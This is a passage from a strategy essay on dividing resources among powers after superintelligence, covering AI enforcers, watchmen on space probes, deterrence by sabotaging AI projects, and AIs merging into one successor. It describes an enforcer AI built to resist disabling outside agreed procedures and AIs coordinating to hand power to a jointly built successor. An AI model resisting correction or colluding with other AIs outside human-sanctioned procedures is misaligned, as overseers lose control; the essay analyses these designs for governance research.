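### Weapons that a few people could make

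Force deters governments better than it deters a small group that is willing to die. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, consider the possibility that superintelligence leads to a "doomsday device", based on biotechnology or nanotechnology, that is cheap and easy to build once someone has invented it. They think containing it could take extreme and novel forms of surveillance and cooperation. They propose that if the world would otherwise suffer a catastrophe, someone should be able to stabilise it in time, whether by establishing a singleton, by intensive global surveillance or by suppressing the dangerous knowledge.

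According to a guess in the 2025 post, watching for biological attacks would be harder than watching for armies, but "ultimately not that hard". A hypothetical example shows why this may be optimistic. Suppose ten million premises worldwide have the necessary equipment and ten of them are making a weapon. Even if the enforcer's test catches 99 percent of real cases and wrongly flags only one innocent site in a thousand, it will raise about 10,000 false alarms and still have roughly a one in ten chance of missing at least one weapon. To do better, the enforcer would have to monitor everyone more closely.

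One commenter proposed making such searches tolerable by limiting what inspectors remember and report. Police need a reason to search a house partly because they enforce many laws and cannot forget what they see. Inspectors who enforced only a ban on weapons that copy themselves could search more widely if they reported nothing else. An AI inspector's memory could be wiped after each visit, leaving only its report on the banned weapon. Another commenter replied that people would not believe the searches served only this purpose, and that governments would be tempted to extend them. Laboratories could instead agree to inspect one another, but a third commenter noted that this helps little if the weapon is cheap enough to make elsewhere.

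The case for a shared enforcer is different for deadly viruses than for borders. A, B and C all lose if a small group in any one of them releases a virus, so they share the goal of preventing it. Each could police its own territory, and they might need a common body only to check that the others were doing the same. One of the post's variants fits this well, with separate AI systems for biological threats, unsafe AI and diplomacy, none of them in charge of everything.

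### Protecting the enforcer itself

Anyone who plans to seize another party's share has a reason to disable the enforcer first. It therefore has to detect attacks on its computers, power supply and weapons, as well as attempts to bribe its technicians or tamper with its software. The post proposes that people be able to shut it down or change its aims only through procedures the parties agree on when they create it. The parties must also decide whom to trust with those procedures. The enforcer should resist all other attempts to disable or change it, but it should let governments publicly argue for its abolition, because an enforcer that treated criticism as a breach would be tyrannical.

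In May 1944, more than a year before the first atomic test, James Conant, the president of Harvard and a senior official in wartime research, sketched how an international nuclear force might protect itself. According to Musto, he wanted to keep the bombs in Canada, guarded by an air force and 10,000 men. If a member country tried to take the bombs, the guards could bomb it, even if it was the United States or Canada. Conant, who kept the plan to himself, saw that the guards could not protect the bombs from the founding countries unless they could act against those countries too.

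Such a force would be hard to run. *Strategic Problems of an International Armed Force* (1963) notes that political sensitivity kept NATO from acknowledging certain contingencies and planning for them. If A, B and C built an enforcer together, it would need detailed plans for war against each of them, and all three would know that.

The shared enforcer must also have its own forces. The American bridge expert Ely Culbertson designed a world police force that combined national contingents of fixed size with what Time's *Freedom From Attack* describes as a "mobile corps" recruited from the smaller nations. But members can take their troops home. Time argued that a confederation borrows its strength from its member nations, which can withdraw it at any moment.

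Suppose that A, B and C each lend the enforcer 1.2 units and keep one. If all three contingents stay with the enforcer, its 3.6 units can beat the parties' combined three. If A withdraws its contingent and attacks, the enforcer has 2.4 units against A's 2.2 and barely wins. If B joins A, the enforcer has 1.2 units against 4.4 and loses badly. Sandys thought that his police force might have to make its weapons in its own factories so that no nation could get hold of them. The same precaution would protect the enforcer's supply of arms and chips.

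### Warnings, diplomacy and trade

An enforcer with several times the force of any country is frightening, and the parties may refuse to build one. The author therefore offers a weaker version, which would prevent wars through diplomacy and other soft power instead of shooting down missiles. This superhuman mediator might find compromises that human diplomats miss, and it could expose bluffs and secret preparations, which would remove one of Fearon's causes of war.

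Much of the effect of force also comes from the threat of using it. The economist Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, distinguished brute force, which simply takes or blocks, from the power to hurt, which influences what others choose. Coercion succeeds if the other side is better off complying than suffering the penalty, so the enforcer must leave A something worth keeping if A obeys. The game theorist Myerson, in *Force and Restraint in Strategic Deterrence*, makes the same point about great powers. Rivals must believe that aggression will bring punishment, but the threat is useless unless they also believe that good behaviour will bring something better. An enforcer that attacked on suspicion would teach the parties that compliance does not protect them. The enforcer therefore needs both restraint and the ability to impose a penalty, which a mediator without force lacks.

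Trade sanctions might be one way to enforce the division. *Can We Prevent Future Wars?*, a 1944 pamphlet from the American Historical Association, set out two objections to relying on an embargo to stop an aggressor that lacks essential materials. The aggressor can stockpile enough for several years and win before it runs out, or it can seize what it needs from weak neighbours. The first objection is even stronger when each party's share of resources is largely self-sufficient.

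The most promising use of soft power is probably to organise the parties' own forces. Suppose an unarmed enforcer watches all three parties and tells B and C as soon as A starts to build beyond its one unit. B and C have two units between them, so if all the forces are of equal quality, A must more than double its own before it can beat them together, and it can no longer do so in secret. The parties might accept an unarmed enforcer much more readily than an armed one.

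The arrangement depends on B and C being willing to fight and strong enough to win. If B joins A to share the spoils, C has one unit against their two. And if A's economy outgrows the others, as in the earlier example, A may eventually be able to beat them both even if they have had years of warning. The mediator can then tell everyone that A is about to attack, but it cannot make A's promise to stay within its share more credible. A mediator persuasive enough to talk A out of attacking would have a power over governments that they might fear as much as an army.

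## Stopping expansion across space

An enforcer could hold A, B and C to their limits on arms and chips for a century and still lose control of the partition if one of them sent a small self-copying machine to another star, where it would find energy and raw materials that nobody owned. A treaty that divides only Earth leaves nearly all resources undivided. If the treaty also divides the stars, the enforcer has to keep each party away from the others' stars before anyone lives there to defend them.

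### What a launch costs

In *Eternity in six hours* (2013), Armstrong and Sandberg asked how hard it would be to send probes to every reachable galaxy. Their plan has four steps and uses only technology that known physics permits.

1. Robots take Mercury apart. They start with one square kilometre of solar panels, mine the surface, and turn the rock into mirrors that orbit the Sun and beam power back. More mirrors mean faster mining, so the planet is gone in 31 years, and most of it disappears in the last four.
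2. Factories build probes around a self-copying machine of 30 grams. Armstrong and Sandberg chose that weight partly because a one-gram acorn can already build a tree.
3. Fixed launchers fire the probes, so that each carries only the fuel it needs to slow down. Two go to each galaxy in case dust destroys one.
4. Each probe that arrives lands on an asteroid or planet, builds its own solar collectors and launches probes to the other stars in its galaxy.

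A probe with fusion rockets weighs 15 tonnes, and launching it at 80 percent of the speed of light takes about 9 × 10²⁰ joules. Launching about 1.5 billion probes takes 1.4 × 10³⁰ joules. The mirrors and launchers together deliver about a sixth of the Sun's output, or 6.3 × 10²⁵ watts, so the whole launch takes 6 hours. Other rockets give similar results.

| Rocket used for slowing down | Launch speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies within reach | Launch time |
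|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2 hours 20 minutes |

A party with a fifth of this power, such as C, would need 30 hours for the fusion version, and a company with a thousandth of this power would need 250 days. A weak party could therefore claim most of what the treaty was supposed to divide.

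Armstrong and Sandberg point out weaknesses in their estimate. If the smallest workable machine weighs 500 tonnes instead of 30 grams, the fusion launch takes 11,400 years. If space holds ten times as much coarse dust as they assumed, even reaching galaxies beyond our own neighbourhood becomes difficult. Neither problem would do much to stop expansion to the nearest stars.

An early start isn't always decisive. Sandberg (2018) calculated in *Space races* that over a billion light-years, a probe can make up for leaving a year late by flying faster by one billionth of the speed of light. When everyone can see what everyone else is doing, the richer party can match its rival's launches with slightly faster ones and win everywhere. But an early start also lets a party gain resources. In one example, a group with 80 percent of the solar system's resources flies straight to a target 200 light-years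 away and arrives after 240 years. A group with the other 20 percent would need about 360 years to fly there directly, but it arrives after 214 if it first spreads to nearby stars and uses their resources to launch a faster probe. At the rates he assumes, 20 years of spreading increases its resources from a fifth of a solar system's to about 22 solar systems' worth.

Sandberg leaves out the time needed to build industry at each stop, which he puts at about 40 years. This delay would spoil the plan over 200 light-years but would hardly matter over millions. The richer group could also defeat the plan by taking the nearby stars itself. The weaker party, C, therefore does best by leaving early and in secret, which gives it a strong reason to cheat.

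### Burning what the race is for

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson works out what happens if nobody owns a star until they reach it. He imagines a wave of colonies. Each one lands at a star, grows for a while and then spends its resources on new probes, most of which are lost on the way.

Suppose a colony can build 1,000 probes and one in 100 survives, so that it founds ten new colonies. Some of its descendants could leave sooner, or build faster probes that take more resources, and still found more than one colony each. They pull ahead and take the unclaimed stars in front. Later, an even hastier group overtakes them. The front stops speeding up only when each colony puts all its growth into reaching the next star and, on average, just one of its probes survives.

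This outcome can arise even if nobody wants it. Colonists who stay to enjoy a star fall behind and find the stars ahead already taken. This favours colonists with locust-like values, who want only to grow and consume as fast as possible. The blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2012) examined how large their advantage would be over a civilisation that fills its stars with happy lives.

Hanson's result requires colonies to differ in their values, make their own decisions, and go through enough generations for the fastest to dominate. Armstrong and Sandberg doubt there would be enough generations. In their plan, two or three launches reach nearly every star, which leaves little opportunity for selection and would make the expansion easier to control centrally. Sandberg also found that even very fast expansion uses only a small part of the resources it reaches.

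Rivals could still waste a great deal within a single generation. Suppose A and B both have probes that fly as fast as probes can, so each can improve its chance of being first only by sending more of them. Sandberg compares such probes to lottery tickets. If a galaxy is worth V, and A's chance of winning it equals A's share of the total spending, A's expected gain from spending x against B's y is xV/(x + y) − x. This is largest when yV/(x + y)² = 1. If B reasons the same way, each spends V/4, and together they waste half the value of the galaxy. Three equal racers would waste two thirds. Real racers would waste less if a few probes were enough to make arrival nearly certain, but nobody knows whether a few would be enough.

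Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, says the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. The treaty could assign each galaxy to a party before anyone leaves. A would then gain nothing by reaching B's galaxy first, as long as something there can stop A's probe from settling.

### Why punishment comes too late

An enforcer based on Earth could not stop C from expanding through the Milky Way, which is roughly 100,000 light-years wide. News travels at the speed of light and a fleet travels more slowly, so if C seizes a star D light-years away, the response arrives at least 2D years later. If C's machines can take a planet apart in 31 years, as in the Mercury calculation, the enforcer would need a garrison within about 15 light-years to arrive before they finish. A fleet from the far side of the galaxy would have to guess how strong C had become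 since the news left. Under the square law from the previous section, a fleet that underestimated C could lose badly.

Forethought adds that someone must be willing to fight the aggressor. If an aggressor conquers an occupied galaxy, neighbouring galaxies may not learn of it until millions of years later, and each would rather strengthen its own defences than put resources into a distant war.

Catching colonists after they have left is also hard. In a March 1998 mailing-list message, Hanson estimated that if colonists get ahead of the permitted wave of expansion, the resources needed to catch them grow roughly exponentially with their lead. The computer scientist Wei Dai had suggested to him that the enforcers would have to be other colonists in the same area. Armstrong and Sandberg had a similar idea. They noted that a group could escape forever by heading for the edge of the reachable universe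 at high speed, so a government that wanted to prevent this would do best to reach most of the universe first and leave "police probes" there, even if it had no other use for it.

The expansion of the universe sets a stricter limit. The philosopher Toby Ord explains in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021) that space between distant galaxies stretches so fast that a signal leaving Earth today can never reach anything now more than 16.5 billion light-years away. About 20 billion galaxies lie within that distance, fewer than 5 percent of those astronomers can observe. A ship that went more than halfway to the limit could never return or send a message home from there. Since volume grows with the cube of distance, seven eighths of the reachable galaxies lie beyond the halfway mark. If C's settlers broke the treaty in one of them, no one on Earth would find out.

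### A watchman on every probe

Forethought's answer is to send the enforcer along with the settlers. Its plan for a watchman on every probe works as follows.

1. Governments settle the watchman's design and rules before the first probe leaves the solar system, which may mean delaying launches.
2. The watchman keeps a decisive advantage in the new colony. It tracks industrial growth and checks that any new superintelligence either shares its aims or cannot interfere with it.
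3. No probe leaves the colony without a copy of the watchman. The watchman also blocks launches that break rules against racing, which would limit how many resources settlers can burn for speed.
4. It stops anyone in the colony from doing what the universal code forbids. For this it probably has to audit how people use computers and other resources.
5. It accepts changes to the code from legitimate authorities. If someone discovers a new way to destroy the universe, for example, every watchman needs to know what to look for.

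A probe's watchman should be able to hold its advantage more easily than an enforcer on Earth, which has to overpower states that already have armies. A watchman that lands with the first 30 grams of machinery can oversee everything anyone builds afterwards. Storing its software would add little weight, since Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that a few grams could hold all the data a probe's AI and blueprints require.

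Even a few extra grams would slow a probe in a race. A fusion rocket travelling at 80 percent of light speed needs about 450 kilograms at launch for each gram that arrives. A five-gram watchman would add about 2.3 tonnes to a probe that otherwise weighs 13.6 tonnes at launch, and a party that left it out could fly faster for the same energy. The rule works only if the enforcer in the solar system applies it to every launch, starting with the first.

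Forethought wants the watchmen to prevent three harms that one colony could do to all the others, even if each colony could easily defend itself. One is unconstrained expansion, the race described above.

Another danger is a physical catastrophe that spreads. Some physicists think that empty space may not be in its most stable state. If so, a powerful enough event might start a bubble of more stable space that grows at the speed of light and destroys all matter it meets. No one outside could see it coming, because no signal could outrun it. Physics may rule this out, and Forethought hopes it does. But small chances add up across many colonies. *What to do in a vulnerable universe*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Ord's point that a civilisation with 100 billion settled systems faces 100 billion centuries' worth of such risk every century. If each system had a one-in-a-trillion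 chance per century of causing a catastrophe, independently of the rest, the chance of at least one would be about 10 percent per century and 63 percent per thousand years.

The third harm is suffering on an astronomical scale, which a cruel or misguided colony could inflict inside its own borders while its neighbours had no way to stop it.

These harms demand different levels of reliability. The reachable galaxies contain at least 10²¹ stars. If every star had a watchman and one in a billion billion failed, about 1,000 would fail. If an escaped colony tried to steal stars, other watchmen would be guarding most of them, so the damage might stay local. If it destroyed the vacuum, no other watchman could contain the damage. Forethought asks for perfect reliability against such a harm, which it admits nobody can achieve today. It would accept looser checks on less serious rules, such as a galactic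 tax, which a few people could evade without destroying the universe.

The tax would pay for things that no colony has reason to fund alone, such as scientific research or defence against aliens. Forethought is unsure about this part. It also suggests that the watchmen could offer optional contract enforcement, which would solve a version of the commitment problem. Suppose Earl on Earth agrees to spend resources on something that Andy in the Andromeda galaxy values, and Andy agrees to run copies of Earl's mind on his computers. If Andy cheats, Earl will have kept his side of the bargain for two million years before he finds out. If both had asked their local watchmen to enforce the contract, Andy's watchman could have checked his computers on the spot.

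Changing the code would be harder than the proposal suggests. Forethought's example is a vote by everyone, after which all the watchmen update their rules. Settlers beyond the halfway mark could receive new rules from Earth but could never send a vote back. Either Earth would govern them without hearing from them, or the code would have to be nearly final when their probes left.

The surveillance might have to cover every large industrial facility in each star system, because the watchman must detect superweapons, secret launches and attempts to disable it. Forethought would not trust any present government with such power, since tools for finding terrorists can also be used to find dissidents. It expects that engineers will eventually be able to build provably secure AI systems that can do nothing except enforce a precisely written code. Its support for the plan depends on such guarantees.

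Forethought also rejects letting settlers leave and govern themselves entirely. If nobody can provide the guarantees, its position leaves little choice but to keep waiting, which requires someone to stop all launches from the solar system.

### Who gets which galaxies, and when

Stopping launches from one solar system is much easier than policing a galaxy, because light travels from the Sun to the outermost planet in about four hours. Each fusion probe in the plan above also takes more energy than humanity now uses in a year, which would be hard to hide. Slow probes are easier to conceal, since a one-kilogram probe at 1 percent of the speed of light needs only about as much energy as a large power station produces in 75 minutes. But it would take more than 400 years to reach the nearest star, while a lawful probe at 80 percent of light speed would get there in under six. Secret slow launches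 would therefore do little harm unless lawful launches were delayed for centuries.

Delaying expansion would put very few galaxies out of reach. Ord calculates that about three become unreachable each year, so a delay of 1,000 years would lose about 3,000 out of 20 billion, or 0.000015 percent. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to the philosopher Phil Torres, calls his Hobbesian picture of space largely flawed and warns that such arguments could delay or prevent human flourishing there. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* notes that companies and governments have strong incentives to move quickly, so a long delay might need more international consensus than is achievable. It suggests deciding in advance how to allocate property in space.

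*AI 2040* discusses how to allocate resources. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published it in July 2026 as a plan for delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The plan is a year-by-year story in which the United States makes only good choices. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, more than a dozen supplements explain the details. The supplement on space governance contains the suggestion that Forethought built on, and also discusses how people might choose and revise a code for settlers.

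In *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, a critic on LessWrong objects to how the story ends. In the critic's account, the distribution of wealth before advanced AI becomes permanent property rights over cosmic resources. Some people buy up other people's galaxies, and a permanent underclass remains, though it is rich by today's standards. The critic would be grateful for this future overall and puts it between the 95th and 99th percentile of how well things might go, but thinks nobody should accept the permanent inequality as a default.

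The objection matters for the enforcer because a watchman that protects property rights protects whatever distribution it starts with. An equal division could give each of ten billion people 100 billion stars. If A, B and C instead divide space according to their wealth or military strength when they sign, every watchman will defend that balance of power for as long as it runs.

This is a reason to delay the allocation as well as the launches, but *Carving up the future*, another forum post, suggests that powerful groups may settle the terms long before anyone builds a probe. A commenter in the *AI 2040* discussion on the Alignment Forum raised a related problem. The supplement accepts that superintelligent AI might need some serious reflection even to define torture and slavery precisely. The commenter asked whether AIs that could do this would need only a little longer to settle most other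 important philosophical questions. If so, parties that had already divided the galaxies would have locked in that division shortly before they could find out whether it was a good one.

### When galaxies drift out of reach

Border enforcement between groups of galaxies might not have to last forever. Gravity holds the Milky Way together with 54 other galaxies in the Local Group, but the space between such groups keeps growing. Ord estimates that in about 150 billion years, roughly eleven times the present age of the universe, light from one group will no longer be able to reach the next. All groups will become isolated at around the same time, and neither armies nor spreading catastrophes could then cross between them.

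Forethought suggests that the watchmen could switch themselves off once people have settled every reachable star. On some cosmological theories, most lives will take place after that, so even very intrusive surveillance would affect only a small fraction of all lives. Switching off the watchmen would also end any protection against suffering inside the isolated groups.

Isolation would separate groups of galaxies, but not the stars within a group. If A, B and C each owned a third of the Local Group, they would remain neighbours, and any need for an enforcer between them would remain. A treaty could avoid this by giving each party whole groups. It could even give them galaxies that are already out of one another's reach. Two settlements 10 billion light-years from Earth in opposite directions would be 20 billion light-years apart, too far for either ever to attack the other. But all three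 parties live on Earth now and would have to cooperate until their probes were well on their way.

Ord's figures assume that the expansion of the universe will keep accelerating, as the standard cosmological model predicts. He notes that some evidence casts doubt on this. If the acceleration stops, distant groups might stay within reach of one another, and it might never be safe to turn the watchmen off.

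## Whether shares could hold without a shared enforcer

A, B and C would have good reasons to avoid putting an enforcer in every star system. It would be intrusive, and nobody yet knows how to build one reliable enough. The claim that partition needs a shared enforcer covers any partition, so one arrangement that keeps the peace without one would refute it. Possible arrangements include old ones, such as forts, threats and neighbours who return favours, and others that only software could use.

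### Shares that guard themselves

Defence dominance would let each party hold its share with its own forces, but the more unequal the parties are, the stronger the defender's advantage must be. Suppose forces are proportional to shares, so that A and B have two units each and C has one. Suppose also that a defending unit is q times as effective as an attacking one. Under Lanchester's square law, C can hold out against A alone if q is more than 4, and against A and B together if q is more than 16. If A grows to 77 times C's size, the ratio it reached over B in the earlier example, C needs a q of about 6,000 to hold out against A alone.

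C also has to guard every star it owns, while an attacker can choose one to attack. If C spreads its unit evenly over 100 systems and A and B send everything against one of them, C needs a q of 160,000. That attack would leave A's and B's own stars unguarded, which might deter them.

Distance could give defenders an advantage that large. An invader has to carry fuel to slow down, which made up nearly all the launch mass of the fusion probes described earlier, while the defenders can build weapons from local rock. But wrecking a star system's industry takes far fewer resources than capturing it, because a projectile doesn't need to slow down. One kilogram at 80 percent of light speed hits with the energy of about 14 megatons of TNT. If A fired it from four light-years away, it would arrive only a year after the light from its launch. So A might be unable to capture C's stars but still able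 to demand tribute for not attacking them.

Even perfect defences protect only what somebody already occupies. If A's probe is first to reach an empty galaxy that the treaty gave to C, A has the defender's advantage. Defence dominance would help settled neighbours maintain a partition, but in unsettled space it makes arriving first more valuable.

### Threats in place of an enforcer

Nuclear deterrence has no common authority above it. It depends on neither side being able to disarm the other with a first strike, a condition that *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses as a formula. Let V be the value of winning, D the damage from retaliation, I the cost of the attempt, and π the chance that a first strike destroys the other side's weapons before it can use them. An attack pays only if

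V > (I + (1 − π)D)/π.

With D = 100 and I = 1, an attacker with a 10 percent chance of disarming its rival needs a prize worth more than 910. At 90 percent, a prize worth a little over 12 is enough. The paper contrasts this with a race to build AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks. The loser of that race has no second strike, because the winner's AI dominates it in every field. If the winner loses control of its AI, the loser is ruined too, so a side that holds back still isn't safe.

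*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes deterring such a race by sabotage, an idea it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If a state makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals disrupt the project before it succeeds, starting with covert sabotage and moving on, if necessary, to open cyberattacks and strikes on data centres. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends the plan partly on the ground that the targets are exposed, since frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too large and hot to hide easily underground. Its main example of a line that states should not cross is AI research that runs without people. Deterrence doesn't require victims to know who sabotaged them, because the expectation of sabotage already makes the project less attractive.

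*Refining MAIM*, an essay by a single author at MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, checks the plan against seven conditions for deterrence and finds it weak on most of them. Fully automated research would be a very late red line, and states would approach it in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack. Rivals would need inspections to see how close a project was, but under the plan they would get those inspections by threatening to respond to what they see. Sabotage may also only cause delays. The Stuxnet computer worm probably affected only 11 percent of the Iranian uranium centrifuges it could have hit. In the war games the author had encountered, the United States and China sabotaged each other's AI projects and both carried on. Delay is a weak penalty when the prize is world dominance, so states would have to threaten wider attacks, which are more likely to escalate.

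The difficulty of seeing what rivals are doing is also the main objection in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest essay in the magazine that Hendrycks edits. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is more hopeful, because states could deliberately make their projects easier to see and sabotage. But states could also do the reverse, and according to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), if projects become resistant to spying, cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles remains, which would be dangerously unstable.

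Hendrycks and Khoja accept part of this. They want MAIM to hold for some years, until states can move to something more stable, and they write that MAIM's more stable forms include verification and enforcement. The MIRI essay would move the line much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which outsiders can watch more easily. Another variant would place most of the chips used for frontier AI under an international body. Each of these changes would bring the plan closer to a shared enforcer.

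States might also hold back without any threat. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that choose whether to pause or race towards superintelligence. Their choice depends on how much damage they expect from a system that escapes control. In one of the model's four worlds, both would rather pause together, but each worries about being the only one to do so. In another, both race because they fear being overtaken more than they fear catastrophe. Fear of losing control would do less to preserve a partition, which begins once A, B and C have superintelligences that obey them. By then that fear would have faded, but they would still be tempted to take more.

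### Copying the winner

Another reason to expect shares to last is that a weaker party can do whatever a stronger one does, on a smaller scale. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) proposed that for any strategy an AI with bad aims could use to shape the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources has an equivalent strategy that wins them about as much flexible influence. If A's best plan is to build solar collectors, reinvest most of the income and keep good guards, C can do the same at half the scale and keep its 20 percent.

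The name comes from a proof about board games where an extra move never hurts a player. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy, and both would win, which is impossible.

The argument gives C less protection than it seems to. Suppose five equal groups compete for a fixed total. If one finds a clever strategy and the other four copy it, symmetry gives each a fifth on average, so the clever group can't count on more than that. This stops a small group from taking over, but it doesn't guarantee any group its fifth. For example, if the five divide the total by majority vote, any three can take everything, even though all five have the same moves available. C would be in the minority if A and B joined forces.

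In a comment on the post, Wei Dai argued that people cannot copy strategies too subtle for them to understand, so an AI that respects its owner's mistakes will do worse than one that simply pursues its own goals. Christiano replied that the AI would serve what its owner would want on reflection, including flexible influence to use later. He shared a related worry, that people might hand their resources to an AI with other aims because it seemed a good idea at the time.

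A party that can tolerate its rival's victory is also easier to coerce than one that can't. Suppose A and B both claim a region that only one can hold. War would destroy the region half the time and otherwise give each an equal chance of winning. Each values winning at 10 and destruction at 0. A values B's rule at 6, while B values A's rule at 0. War is then worth 4 to A and 2.5 to B, so A would rather give in than fight, and B would rather fight than give in. B can therefore credibly threaten war, but A can't, because B knows that A wouldn't carry out the threat.

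The hardest rivals to copy are pure growth-seekers, whose values the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls locust-like. Suppose a party travelling at about 80 percent of light speed could burn up a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 percent faster. Over a billion light-years, it would arrive 12 million years earlier. A locust-like party would always make this trade, and A could keep up only by burning the galaxies it wanted to use. Two parties who both dislike waste can agree to slow down, but a locust-like party loses what it cares about by slowing down, and it may also enjoy an arms race.

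Less extreme differences can have the same effect. A party that refuses to lie, has to protect fragile human bodies, or uses resources to make sure its descendants share its values is at a disadvantage against a less scrupulous rival. Nobody knows how much these disadvantages would matter between stars, and if they turned out to be small, copying might still work well enough.

A locust civilisation would have to solve hard engineering problems against clever rivals, and it might contain consciousness, invention and a changing variety of ways to live. Someone who found that acceptable would have less reason to stop it. Everyone else would have to prevent parties from creating agents with such values, or keep those agents from growing large. That would require an enforcer to watch what each owner builds inside its share.

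### Returning favours

Neighbours, unlike Fearon's gunslingers, usually expect to meet again. The usual model of such dealings is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties choose in each period whether to cooperate or cheat. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat, and a party that cheats a cooperating partner gets 5. Suppose each party cooperates until it learns that the other has cheated, then never does so again. If cheating has no consequences for L periods, the cheat collects 5 for L periods and 1 in every period after that. With d as the weight on the next period, cooperating is worth 3/(1 − d) and cheating is worth

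(5 − 4d^L)/(1 − d).

Cooperation is worthwhile as long as d^L is at least 1/2. A perfectly patient party would discount the future only because the relationship might end, through a collapse, a conquest or a change of values. For such a party, d is the chance that the relationship survives another year. The longer the delay L, the lower the yearly risk of the relationship ending must be for cooperation to remain worthwhile.

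| Years before cheating has consequences | Highest yearly chance that the relationship ends |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 |
| 10 | 1 in 15 |
| 100 | 1 in 145 |
| 100,000 (news crossing the Milky Way) | 1 in 144,000 |
| 2 million (news from Andromeda) | 1 in 2.9 million |

On Earth, where satellites might reveal a breach within days, the condition is easy to meet. Between galaxies it requires a stability that no human institution has shown. The limit is even stricter than the last figure if the response has to travel back. In Forethought's example, Earl's refusal to pay any more would take another two million years to affect Andy, so the yearly risk would have to stay below about 1 in 5.8 million.

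The formula assumes that the victim survives to respond. Suppose a cheat can instead launch an attack meant to leave the victim unable to respond. The cheat gets 5 in every period if the attack works, and both sides get 1 in every period if it fails. If s is the chance of success, attacking is worth 1 + 4s per period on average, compared with 3 for cooperating. Attacking is therefore the better choice whenever s is above one half, however patient the parties are.

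The best evidence for reciprocity comes from villages. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom described communities that had managed shared pastures, forests and irrigation canals for centuries without a government running them. In Törbel, Switzerland, a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the common mountain pasture than they could feed through the winter. Long-lived commons tended to have clear boundaries, easy monitoring, and light penalties for a first offence that grew with repetition. Light penalties matter because monitors make mistakes, and parties who never forgive, as in the model above, would stop cooperating permanently after one false alarm.

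A, B and C are fewer than the families of Törbel, which should make it easier for them to watch one another. But no villager could double his strength in a year or kill all his neighbours in one night. The villagers also appointed an official to fine offenders, and he kept half of each fine. Ostrom's cases show that people can manage without an outside ruler when they create a modest enforcer of their own. That arrangement is closer to the thin enforcer than to pure reciprocity.

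### Promises that others can read

In Fearon's argument, peace fails because A cannot bind its future self, but software might make that possible. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz considered players who leave their decisions to computer programs that can read one another's code. Suppose each party in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma uses a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and cheats otherwise. Both cooperate and get 3. If one party switches to any other program, its opponent's program cheats and the party that switched gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching. This works even if the parties never meet again and have no court to enforce a deal.

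This first version fails if the two programs differ by even a comma. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz and colleagues, 2014) instead has each program search for a proof that the other will cooperate with it, and uses a theorem of mathematical logic to show that two such programs can cooperate even if their code differs. *Robust Program Equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2019) has a simpler method, in which the program cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise simulates how the other program would act towards it and copies that. The small probability keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever.

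In the earlier example of A's rise, A could publish code that gives B half of everything in every later period. If B could confirm that this code controlled A's forces, keeping the peace would be worth 10 to B and attacking only 6. This possibility is the most serious challenge to the claim that shares need an enforcer, because it would remove the problem the enforcer was supposed to solve.

B would have trouble confirming this, because it has to know that the code it reads is the code that runs, that A can't replace it next year, and that A hasn't hidden a second system with its own weapons. Today's large AI systems consist of billions of numbers that their makers cannot fully interpret, so reading one is much harder than reading a short program. To rule out a hidden system, B would also need something like the inspections of factories and chips that an enforcer would carry out. Over long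 distances, the code would also be out of date when it arrived, since a copy sent from Andromeda would take more than two million years to reach the Milky Way.

Readable promises also don't determine who gets what, since Tennenholtz showed that they can support a wide range of outcomes in which each party gets at least what it could secure for itself. A party that commits first could announce that it will attack unless it receives 90 percent, and the others might do best to give in. This gives each party a reason to commit early, perhaps before thinking carefully about what to demand.

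If A, B and C do manage to agree on one division, each of them runs code that keeps to the treaty and acts against anyone who breaks it. This resembles the shared moral code with no separate ruler that Bostrom described. The parties have no separate enforcer, but they still share a minimal target, and each holds a copy of it.

### Building one successor

AIs that can inspect one another might go further. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that several AIs could jointly build one successor to represent their combined goals, or find a way to fuse their minds. Once they had handed everything over, none of them would have forces left to break the agreement.

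The parties could make the handover safer by doing it gradually. If A, B and C start with equal forces and transfer them in 100 equal steps, a party that skips a step keeps only 1 percent more of its original force than the others. Once each has handed over more than half, the successor can beat all three together if its units are as good as theirs. The parties would be most exposed before that point, because the successor might still lose to a party that had kept a secret reserve.

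This arrangement still requires a shared target, because the successor is a single agent with power over everyone and a goal that all parties have accepted. If it pursues a mixture of their aims, the parties have to settle how much weight each set of values gets, which dividing the resources was supposed to make unnecessary. They could instead instruct it only to protect the shares of 40, 40 and 20 percent, but it would then be a shared enforcer.

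People might also be unable to take part. The supplement argues that humans lack the skill to design a mind that AIs would trust, or to tell an honest proposal from one that would cheat them. Human governments would need AIs to check the successor for them, and would have to trust those AIs first.

### Property among AIs

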